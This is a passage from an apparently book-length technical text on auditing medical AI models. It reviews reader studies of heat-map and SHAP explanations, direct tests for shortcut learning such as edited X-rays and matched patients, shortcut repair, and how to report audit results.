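Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned of this kind of failure in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map doesn't show which feature in the highlighted area the model used, so readers have to decide for themselves, and they tend to assume it was the one they would have used. A map that highlights a sensible place therefore seems to confirm that the model reasoned sensibly, even though the reader supplied the reasoning.

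They concluded that current methods can't justify decisions about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough internal and external validation instead.

Jabbour and colleagues' result fits this argument but goes beyond it. Highlighted bones are hard to mistake for a sign of pneumonia, so readers had less room for a charitable interpretation. They may have found one anyway or paid little attention to the maps, and we can't tell which from diagnostic accuracy alone.

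### Later trials

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, on eight chest X-rays each. A simulated AI gave correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. One group saw boxes around the important regions, and the other saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with typical images. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with typical images. The study had too few wrong-advice cases to detect a modest difference between the groups.

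Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. But radiologists had prepared the boxes, and no group saw advice without an explanation. The trial therefore shows how physicians respond to a mark on an X-ray, but it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM or a similar method helps them.

Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reported a more favourable trial from *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. This appears to be the same trial that Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, since the participants, scans and conditions match. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with AI advice,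 and with AI advice plus annotations on the scan.

Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who is right on 70% of scans would then be right on about 81%. However, the comparison is with no AI, so the figure combines the effect of the advice with that of the annotations.

Gaube and colleagues found that annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice, and that rejecting correct advice did more harm overall than accepting wrong advice. But the AI was right in 80% of cases, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. The balance could be different for a model with a serious fault.

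Other studies found smaller benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant.

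In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 clinical examinations of arms and hands. They showed 94 radiographers and students the model's diagnosis and Grad-CAM maps. This feedback improved participants' accuracy except when the model was wrong. It also didn't improve students' accuracy when the patient had an abnormality. Participants' trust in the model fell during the study.

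A *Nature Medicine* study of skin images (August 2026) included primary care physicians and people without clinical training, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians were more resistant to wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

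### Satisfaction, trust, accuracy and error detection

A reader study can measure whether clinicians like an explanation (satisfaction), whether they rely on the model (trust), how often their diagnoses are right (accuracy), and how often they reject wrong outputs or faulty models (error detection). An explanation can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each. Participants saw 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different models, but one model supplied all the findings. The researchers chose cases so that it was right 70% of the time.

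| Outcome | Written explanation compared with heat map |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Better average rank: 1.85 against 3.11, where 1 is best |
| Trust | Participants thought the heat-map model was 17% less accurate |
| Accuracy on all cases | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 6.2 percentage points lower |

Participants ranked heat maps slightly below no explanation. The most popular format was also the one that left doctors most exposed to the AI's mistakes.

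Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. Highly rated explanations improved participants' accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to agree with a wrong finding when it came with a highly rated written explanation than when it came with no explanation. The radiologists rated medical content, not faithfulness to the model, so an explanation could persuade participants by being medically sound, whether or not it described how the model reached its finding.

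Opinion surveys miss these effects. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five displays. A saliency map scored lowest, at 3.62 out of 5, and a map of the model's certainty scored highest, at 4.18. But the researchers had drawn both maps in illustration software, so the scores don't show whether a real map would expose an error.

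Even a trial that measures clinicians' accuracy can't show whether they catch the AI's errors if the AI never makes any. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a study that used only correct AI advice, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

### Explanations for auditors and developers

One reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, supported by Gaube and colleagues' results, is that explanations help at the bedside when the advice is right. A hospital with a well-validated model could reasonably show annotations to stop doctors dismissing good advice. But the benefit depends on the model being right, so the hospital has to establish the model's accuracy without relying on the explanations.

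Another reply is that explanations can help developers and auditors even if they don't help doctors with individual patients. Ghassemi and colleagues accepted this. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants spent about 40 seconds on average on an X-ray with a heat map. An auditor can spend days comparing hundreds of maps, find out where the images came from, and edit the images to test a suspicion. If the auditor misreads a map, the usual result is a wasted experiment. But auditors also make assumptions, and in the earlier 200-person study, heat maps did not lead participants to clearly reject the shortcut models.

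Developers may also overestimate how much clinicians want these tools. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team that expected to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM. The clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations, and the team settled on a graph of the model's predictions in five-second windows. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the AI experts focused more on technical details and performance measures.

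Software can also withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw inaccurate predictions and 62% when the software withheld them. The difference was not statistically significant, and withholding predictions increased false negatives.

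### Running a review panel

Some panels measure little more than whether clinicians approve of the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP values, and 11 agreed that the reports increased trust. They saw no faulty reports for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have trusted those just as much.

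A panel that tests error detection could work like this:

1. Prepare sound models and faulty ones, such as models with a planted shortcut.
2. Choose cases on which the sound and faulty models are right equally often. Otherwise, readers can identify the faulty ones from their wrong answers and ignore the explanations.
3. Include two controls: predictions with no explanation, and predictions paired with an explanation from the wrong model.
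4. Give the models neutral names, show them in random order, and don't tell readers how many are faulty.
5. Ask readers to record their own diagnosis before they see any AI output. The *Nature Medicine* study found that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations first.
6. Fix the questions, the main outcome and the pass mark before the first session, and register them publicly, as Kayser and colleagues did with their study plan.

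Wrong-model explanations show whether readers respond to the model or just to the presence of an explanation. If readers rate these the same as the real ones, the ratings are not evidence that the real ones are faithful. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar control, in which the researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs in ten cases without telling the physicians. Experts also checked that the shuffled explanations did not match plausible but rare clinical situations. This check makes it clearer that the shuffled explanations are wrong, but it also makes them easier to spot, so an audit should also include wrong explanations that look plausible.

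Auditors can record clinicians' actions as well as their opinions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw safe or unsafe AI advice with an explanation, and then confirmed or changed their doses. A shift towards an unsafe dose measures harmful reliance more directly than a trust rating does.

Scoring has to count false alarms, meaning sound models that readers reject. Suppose readers who see explanations reject 70% of the faulty models and 50% of the sound ones, while readers who see only predictions reject 45% and 25%. The explanations have raised the detection rate, but the gap between faulty and sound models is 20 points in both groups, so readers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the models apart.

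Small panels can detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in how often clinicians spot a faulty model, a panel needs about 90 independent judgements of faulty models in each group. Judgements from the same clinician are not fully independent, so the real number is higher.

### Language models that turn SHAP values into prose

Many clinicians find SHAP plots hard to use, and some developers now have a language model put the values into words. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result plus SHAP, but this is useful only if the advice is right.

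Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts deaths in hospital from acute heart failure. A language model writes an explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's clinical notes and a curated set of medical facts. These explanations scored 0.807 on measures meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for SHAP's own output. The researchers supply the notes and medical facts to reduce the risk that the language model produces plausible but incorrect statements.

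Those additions help keep the text medically accurate, but they can make it less faithful to the model. The predictive model doesn't read the clinical notes, so a sentence based on them may be true of the patient but have nothing to do with the prediction. The medical facts include whether each input should raise or lower risk, so the language model could play down an unexpected sign.

Given the pneumonia model's negative value for asthma, for example, a language model might write that the patient's asthma is well controlled and therefore adds little risk. This sounds reasonable, but it invents a fact about the patient and hides the negative sign, which a clinician might have questioned. A prose summary can also present log-odds as percentage points, leave out the baseline, or rank two nearly tied inputs as if one clearly mattered more.

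Fluent wording may make such mistakes harder to notice. In the *Nature Medicine* study, explanations from language models raised users' confidence even when the AI was wrong, and users often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

An auditor can test the writing step separately by reversing the sign of one SHAP value before passing it to the language model. If the text still gives the textbook direction, it describes general medical knowledge rather than the clinical model. Software can also compare every number and sign in the text with the SHAP output. Statements from notes or guidelines should be labeled, and the original values should appear beside the text so that readers can check it.

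## Confirming a suspicion by testing the model directly

A suspicion about a model may come from a heat map, a SHAP value with an unexpected sign or a clinician's remark. To test it, the auditor restates it as a prediction about the model's output that could be wrong. For example, the suspicion that a classifier relies on the side marker becomes the prediction that adding this marker to X-rays without a pneumothorax will turn some negative results positive. The auditor also decides on the images, the marker's size and position, and the classifier's threshold before running the test.

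### Adding a marker to 200 X-rays

Suppose an auditor takes 200 X-rays, each from a different patient, that the classifier correctly calls negative. The auditor pastes the marker into the same corner of each one and runs the classifier again. Thirty turn positive, a rate of 15%. With p for the rate and n for the number of images, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.15 ± 0.05,

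or about 10 to 20%. This rate is the same kind of measure as the spurious score from the planted-shortcut tests.

Pasting anything onto an image might disturb the classifier, so the test needs a control. Suppose a blank rectangle of the same size turns four images positive, all of them among the 30 that the marker turned positive. The marker's content then accounts for the other 26 of the 200 images, or 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 18.

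*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which researchers trained classifiers for pleural effusion on data that linked the X-ray view to the diagnosis at ten different strengths. They then used software to redraw each test image in the other view. The stronger the link in training, the more predictions changed. The effect of random alterations to the images, which served as a control, did not vary with the strength of the link, so the classifiers were responding to the view and not to editing in general.

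If none of the 200 images had turned positive, the formula above would give an interval of zero width, which is far too narrow. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no changes in 200 images is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 1.5%, so the auditor can report 1.5% as a 95% upper bound. This bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it.

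The bound applies only to this marker, at this size and position, on negative X-rays like those in the sample, and at this threshold. It doesn't cover other hospitals or cases where the marker appears with another cue. It also doesn't show whether removing the marker from a true positive would change the model's answer to negative. The marker could raise every score from 0.10 to 0.45 without changing any answers at a threshold of 0.50, so the auditor should record the scores as well as the answers.

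An upper bound of 1.5% is not necessarily small. If a hospital takes 5,000 negative X-rays a year with this marker, the result is consistent with up to 75 extra false alarms a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 images with no changed predictions.

With patient records, an auditor tests the model by changing a number. The edited record has to stay realistic, so an auditor who raises creatinine should also recalculate eGFR.

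### Comparing real patients

Some cues are hard to edit because they are spread across the whole image, as traces of a scanner or a busy emergency department can be. An auditor can instead compare patients who have the disease with similar patients who don't.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with a network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays. Networks using the same images could identify the scanner model almost perfectly, and most of the patient and hospital variables were associated with fracture. The researchers built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike:

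| Test set | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| Random controls | 0.77 |
| Controls matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

The last result has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than guessing once the groups were matched. Its apparent skill had come mainly from the matched variables, although the test can't show which of them mattered most. Badgeley and colleagues also reanalysed another team's fracture model, which kept an AUROC of 0.99 after matching. That result is reassuring, but they had fewer variables to match on, and matching can't rule out that a model relies on a cue nobody recorded.

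Measuring performance by subgroup is simpler. For a suspected chest-drain shortcut, the auditor sorts patients into four groups, with and without a pneumothorax and with and without a drain, and measures accuracy in each. Overall accuracy can hide very low accuracy in one group. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on breast-cancer tissue images in which a colour cast almost always matched the diagnosis. The classifier was 99% accurate on validation images with the same pattern, but 9.2% accurate in the worst group of a balanced test set.

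If a classifier misses more collapsed lungs on X-rays without a chest drain, it may be relying on the drain, or those collapses may be smaller and harder for any classifier to detect. Editing the drain out of X-rays that have one would help separate the two explanations. A fall in accuracy at another hospital is also ambiguous, because the patients, scanners and labels may all differ.

Retraining without the cue tests whether a new model can perform well without it, not whether the original model uses it. The new model may rely on a proxy for the cue, as with asthma, so it needs its own audit.

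### Generated images and an audit of skin classifiers

An auditor can paste in only the cues they have thought of, but counterfactual images can suggest others. A counterfactual image is a real image altered so that the classifier's output changes, and comparing it with the original shows what the classifier responds to. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a tool for editing chest X-rays, notes that recent methods for making these images often use image generators that follow text instructions.

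In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactuals to audit how five classifiers tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes. A journal published the audit as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the five, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps. ModelDerm and DeepDerm came from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller reconstruction of a competition winner.

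The audit had four steps:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained two generators, one for close-up images taken through a dermatoscope and one for ordinary photographs. Each generator redrew a picture in two versions, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant, while keeping both realistic and close to the original.
2. They discarded pairs with visible flaws and pairs that failed to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. They kept versions of 100 dermatoscope images and 92 photographs.
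3. Two dermatologists examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had called malignant. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction it pushed the classifier.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or the number of colours. But features of the background skin also affected predictions, including hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness, none of which is an established sign of melanoma.

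In ordinary photographs, darker background skin consistently pushed the classifiers towards predicting malignancy. The effect was most prominent in the competition model, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images couldn't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, lighting or both.

The researchers tested one of these findings directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, matching the counterfactuals. They couldn't do the same for most other differences, because no reliable software could change a feature such as a pigment network and nothing else.

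Heat maps would probably have missed most of this. A bright patch on the lesion could reflect darker pigment, extra colours or an irregular network, and a heat map can't mark a change in colour balance because it has no specific location. DeGrave and colleagues present this as a judgement and did not measure it, but it follows from what a heat map can display. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* makes a similar case for tissue slides.

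Agreement with the dermatologists was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. All five classifiers performed unsatisfactorily on an outside set of 282 images that none of the developers had used for training. That set had more varied skin tones and rarer conditions, so this test alone couldn't show why the classifiers failed.

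The method has its own limits. How often a difference appears depends not only on the classifier's sensitivity to the feature, but also on how common the feature is and how easily dermatologists notice it. Dermatologists may also have no words for some of the patterns a classifier uses. The method is also slow. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor, and at the reported pace, 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

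Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals need to look realistic. DeGrave and colleagues trained their generators to produce believable images of skin. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that counterfactuals don't have to be clinically plausible, because an audit studies the classifier, not the disease. Its method takes the parts of similar images that drive the classifier's decision and inserts them until the decision changes. This can probe the classifier's behaviour more directly, but an unrealistic image may trigger a response that no real patient's image would, so realistic edits are better evidence for predicting harm in a clinic.

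### Looking at features inside the network

An auditor with access to the network can also examine its internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features represent something a person can recognise. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten features could retain up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. They used a language model to describe the features in words.

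Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used such features to look for the chest-drain shortcut. In their training set of 1,152 X-rays, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. From a dictionary of 12,288 features, they kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. They then had a language model score each feature from 0 to 10 on how likely it was to mark something other than evidence of the disease.

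The language model had no drain labels, but drains were among the 38 features that scored 8 or more, along with electrocardiogram leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used these features to sort a separate set of X-rays and estimate which internal patterns represented the suspected cues. The estimated patterns almost completely contained the pattern produced by annotated drain labels.

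This is a promising way to find cues that nobody listed in advance, although drains were already widely suspected as a shortcut and the training data made that shortcut as strong as possible. Finding a drain feature shows only that the network represents drains. Fel and colleagues distinguish between what a network encodes and what its output relies on. To show that the output relies on drains, someone still has to change the feature, or the drain itself, and see whether the output changes.

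### Choosing a test

The costs below are rough and assume that the hospital already has suitable images or records.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cue | Permission to submit edited cases | Low | Strong for that cue on similar cases |
| Compare matched patients | Scores, diagnoses and patient details | Low to moderate | Strong that the matched variables matter, weak on which one |
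| Measure subgroups | Scores, diagnoses and a label for the cue | Low to moderate | Strong on who is affected, weak on the cause |
| Validate at another hospital | The model and new patients with known diagnoses | High | Strong on performance there, weak on the cause |
| Retrain without the cue | Training data and code | High | Strong on whether a new model can manage without it, weak on the old one |
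| Generate counterfactuals | Usually the network itself | High | Good for finding cues, which then need their own tests |
| Inspect internal features | The network itself | Moderate to high | Shows what the network represents, not what it relies on |

For a vendor's closed model, usually only the first four are possible. Changing the cue should normally come first, because it takes little work and tests the suspicion directly. Subgroup results then show whether the effect harms real patients.

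### Removing the shortcut

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the developer can try to remove it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways to do this. In one experiment, they trained networks to detect pleural effusion on X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on the standard test set and on one that reversed the pattern.

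Rebalancing repeats examples with rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training. Disentanglement splits the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. The version in the table measures that dependence using distance correlation.

| Training method | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, reversed test | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease part |
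|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Disentanglement | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The model with ordinary training also scored 0.79 on a test set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, so only the reversed set made the problem obvious. Rebalancing produced nearly all of the improvement here. It left more information about sex in the disease part than the combined method did, but that doesn't prove the diagnosis still relied on that information. Adding disentanglement helped more on retinal scans with an artificial image defect, where it raised the AUROC on the reversed set from 0.90 to 0.98. Both methods need a label for the shortcut on every training image.

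Repairs are less reliable when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on nine versions of the small, imbalanced datasets they had used to test SpRAy. Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best overall, with the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions. It generates images that change the classifier's answer, has an expert judge whether the true class has also changed, and adds the misleading images to the training data with their correct labels. The "expert" in these tests was a network trained on unbiased data, which may be more consistent than a busy clinician.

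On one version of the tissue data, even this method lowered accuracy in the worst-performing group of patients from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to the groups with the largest errors, raised it to 75.6%.

Fel and colleagues tried to repair their pneumothorax classifier by penalising its final layer for responding to the suspected cues. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result. The repair made the classifier less dependent on drains, but the classifier was still not good at finding collapsed lungs. An accuracy of 56% is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. It is also imprecise, because each test group had only 25 patients, and 14 correct answers out of 25 give a 95% interval of about 37 to 73%.

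After any repair, the developer should repeat the original edit test on new images and check every subgroup again.

### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation of a black box has to differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it completely could replace it. With an additive model, the auditor can read exactly what each input adds to a patient's prediction from that input's curve, and so doesn't need a separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

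On tabular data, simpler models are often only slightly less accurate than complex ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests. This is a general claim, not a result for hospital data, but in the pneumonia records discussed earlier, an additive model did slightly better than a random forest. A hospital can compare the two kinds of model by training both on its own data and testing them on the same held-out patients.

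Some researchers convert a complex model into a readable one after training. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) applies this approach to heart transplantation. A nomogram is a chart on which a clinician adds up points to estimate a patient's risk. If a hospital uses the chart itself, auditors need to validate the chart's predictions, because they can differ from the original model's.

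A readable model can still be unsafe, as the curve for asthma showed, but its users can see the problem and correct it.

The accuracy objection is stronger for images. A separate curve for each pixel would be useless, because the same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in the next. Rudin thought interpretable models could replace black boxes in some computer-vision tasks, but such models need meaningful inputs, such as the width of the heart or the size of a nodule. If a neural network measures these, auditors have to check its measurements. They would also have to check the feature descriptions in an interpretable model built on Wesp and colleagues' ten features, and even in that study's best case the model would lose about 12% of the original performance.

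## Reporting what the audit supports

An audit report should let someone else repeat the tests and judge whether the conclusions follow from them. Suppose a hospital audits its own pneumothorax classifier because staff suspect that it responds to printed side markers. With invented results, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Adding a side marker to a negative X-ray does not turn the result positive. More than 4 changes in 200 would count against the claim. |
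| Model | Version 3.2, with a checksum (a code that changes if the file does), the preprocessing code and the threshold of 0.50 |
| Data | 600 X-rays from 2025, one per adult, drawn at random from two emergency departments; none from the training data; labels from two radiologists |
| Explainer settings | Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, for the raw pneumothorax score; package version, colour scale and cut-off |
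| Stability | Median similarity of 0.88 between maps before and after a slight contrast change; below 0.61 for the least stable tenth |
| Faithfulness | Deletion area of 0.31, against 0.48 for random order, with black fill; 0.35 against 0.46 with blurred fill |
| Heat-map review | Readers suspected the marker in 13 of 50 maps |
| Planted shortcut | Readers suspected the marker in 41 of 50 maps from a network trained to rely on it, and in 12 of 50 from a normal network |
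| Direct test | 0 of 200 results changed; the largest rise in score was 0.04 |
| Not examined | Children, bedside X-rays, other hospitals, cues other than the side marker |

Readers of the report need the planted-shortcut results to interpret the heat-map review. Reviewers found 13 of 50 maps suspicious, but they were almost as suspicious of maps from a network that doesn't rely on the marker. The last row needs to be just as specific, naming the patients or cues that remain untested instead of saying "further validation is needed."

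The report should also list every explanation method the auditor tried, since an auditor who runs five methods and shows only one can choose the most flattering result. The auditor should select example maps at random and state the rule for selecting them.

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* proposes pass-or-fail checks for explanations. One is to repeat the SHAP analysis over 1,000 resamples of the data or several random seeds, and fail the model if its leading inputs change rank substantially or their effects change direction. The paper sets no numerical limit, so the auditor has to set one in advance. Failing the model on this check alone is too hasty, because the instability may come from the explainer.

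Another check fails a model if its key explanations depend mostly on inputs that have no plausible mechanism linking them to the outcome. This could reject a sound model that uses whether a patient ate breakfast to correct a glucose reading. It is better to report the mismatch between the explanations and plausible mechanisms, and how the auditor investigated it.

### An explanation card for a heart-disease prediction

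A full audit record is too long for a doctor to read beside each prediction. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose are much shorter, and they make the provider, rather than the user, responsible for working out which conclusions an explanation supports.

Their medical example is for a doctor who wants to understand why a model classified a patient as having heart disease. It contains:

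| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | A score of 0.565; positive scores mean "sick", and higher scores mean more certainty |
| Local region | Men aged 29–62 with resting blood pressure of 112–160 mmHg, cholesterol of 157–325 mg/dL, and stated limits for four other inputs, including maximum heart rate |
| Dots | The patient's SHAP value for age and those of similar patients |
| Solid line | The typical SHAP value at each age in the region |
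| Dotted lines | The largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only age changes |

The full card repeats the plot for the other inputs. Software finds the 50 most similar patients, and the region is the box that contains them. This region can be wide, as the age range shows.

Günther and colleagues designed the card to prevent three misreadings. One is that a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old's age may assume that similar patients of about that age have similar values. In one of their examples, the dots show that a random forest's SHAP values for age were positive for some patients and negative for others of nearly the same age.

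The other two misreadings come from a dependence plot. If a 53-year-old has a SHAP value of zero for age, the doctor may conclude that the 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher at 53. If the dots rise across the whole plot, the doctor may conclude that predicted risk always rises with age. Either conclusion can be wrong, because changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs.

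For example, suppose a score depends only on age and on whether exercise brings on chest pain (angina). Ageing from 43 to 53 lowers the score by 0.1 for patients with angina and raises it by 0.7 for those without. Half the background patients have angina, so the average effect of ageing is +0.3.

For a patient with angina, age's SHAP value rises by 0.1, the average of −0.1 and +0.3, and angina's SHAP value falls by 0.2. The score therefore falls by 0.1, even though a dependence plot for patients with angina shows age's SHAP value rising by 0.1. Günther and colleagues found a real case in which the plot's dots rose with age but the patient's prediction fell.

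The dotted lines help prevent this mistake. For each patient in the region, software changes the age, reruns the model and draws a curve of the results, shifted to pass through that patient's dot. The dotted lines mark the highest and lowest curves at each age. If they lie at −0.10 and +0.05 at age 53, changing the patient's age from 43 to 53 would raise the score by 0.12 to 0.27. If they lie at −0.60 and +0.40, the change could be from −0.38 to +0.62, so the card can't support a claim about whether the score would rise or fall.

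The most useful part of the card comes from changing an input and running the model again, not from SHAP. The same boosted-tree model produced narrow lines for one patient and wide ones for another, so a provider can't check one card and assume the rest are fine.

### The guarantees behind the card

Two mathematical results support the card's design. The first concerns stability. Suppose that, everywhere in region U, the SHAP value of input j stays within ε_j of the patient's own:

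|e_j(x) − e_j(patient)| ≤ ε_j for every x in U.

By the sum rule, the prediction then can't vary within the region by more than the sum of the ε_j. For a model whose outputs run from 0 to 1, Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is informative if this sum is smaller than either f(x) or 1 − f(x). An informative explanation rules out some patterns of predictions for other patients.

This is a weak requirement. With a prediction of 0.64 and total tolerances of 0.60, the explanation meets it but rules out only predictions below 0.04 for similar patients. The card therefore has to show the actual spread.

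The second result concerns whether a dependence plot can describe the prediction. It does so exactly for an additive model. For other models, let ε be the most that any input's SHAP value varies, on average, among patients in the region with the same value of that input, measured as a variance. Then an additive model g can approximate the original with

average of [f(x) − g(x)]² over U ≤ d² × ε,

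where d is the number of inputs. If there are ten inputs and each SHAP value has a standard deviation of 0.01 once its own input is fixed, the typical error of the additive approximation is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

The card still has gaps. Its dotted lines cover only the patients that the software tested, not every possible patient in the box. They also hold the other inputs fixed, although maximum heart rate, for instance, tends to fall with age. The score of 0.565 is the model's raw output, but a doctor might read it as a probability of 56.5%. If the output is in log-odds, as is usual for boosted trees, the probability is about 64%.

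Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misreadings. They describe their SHAP card as more technical than their card for loan applicants and hope others will develop simpler ones.

### Three overclaims and their replacements

The wording of a conclusion should follow from the tests in the record. Here are three typical overclaims, with replacements based on invented results:

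| Overclaim | What the evidence might support |
|---|---|
| "The model relies on clinically valid features." | "In 1,000 admissions from 2025, eight of the ten inputs with the largest average SHAP values were on a list that three clinicians wrote beforehand, and seven of the eight had the expected sign. Realistic changes to each of the eight moved the predicted risk by a median of 1 to 6 percentage points." |
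| "Heat maps confirm that the classifier ignores artefacts." | "Adding a side marker to 200 negative X-rays changed no results, so the true rate for similar images is probably below 1.5%. The audit did not test other artefacts." |
| "Lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would cut this patient's risk by 15%." | "Entering a cholesterol value 40 mg/dL lower reduces the predicted risk from 20% to 17%. This does not estimate the effect of treatment." |

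"Relies on clinically valid features" combines several claims. The match with the clinicians' list shows that the explanation is plausible, and the edits show that the model uses those inputs. Neither shows that the model uses them soundly, so the replacement wording leaves out "valid". It also includes the findings that two leading inputs were not on the list and one had an unexpected sign.

The second replacement doesn't mention heat maps, because the direct test provides the evidence. The third keeps the model's arithmetic but drops the medical advice. An auditor who can't write a sentence this specific probably hasn't tested the claim.

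### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the main rules and reporting standards requires SHAP, LIME or saliency maps, or accepts any of them as proof that a model's predictions have a sound basis. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring explanations. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use it.

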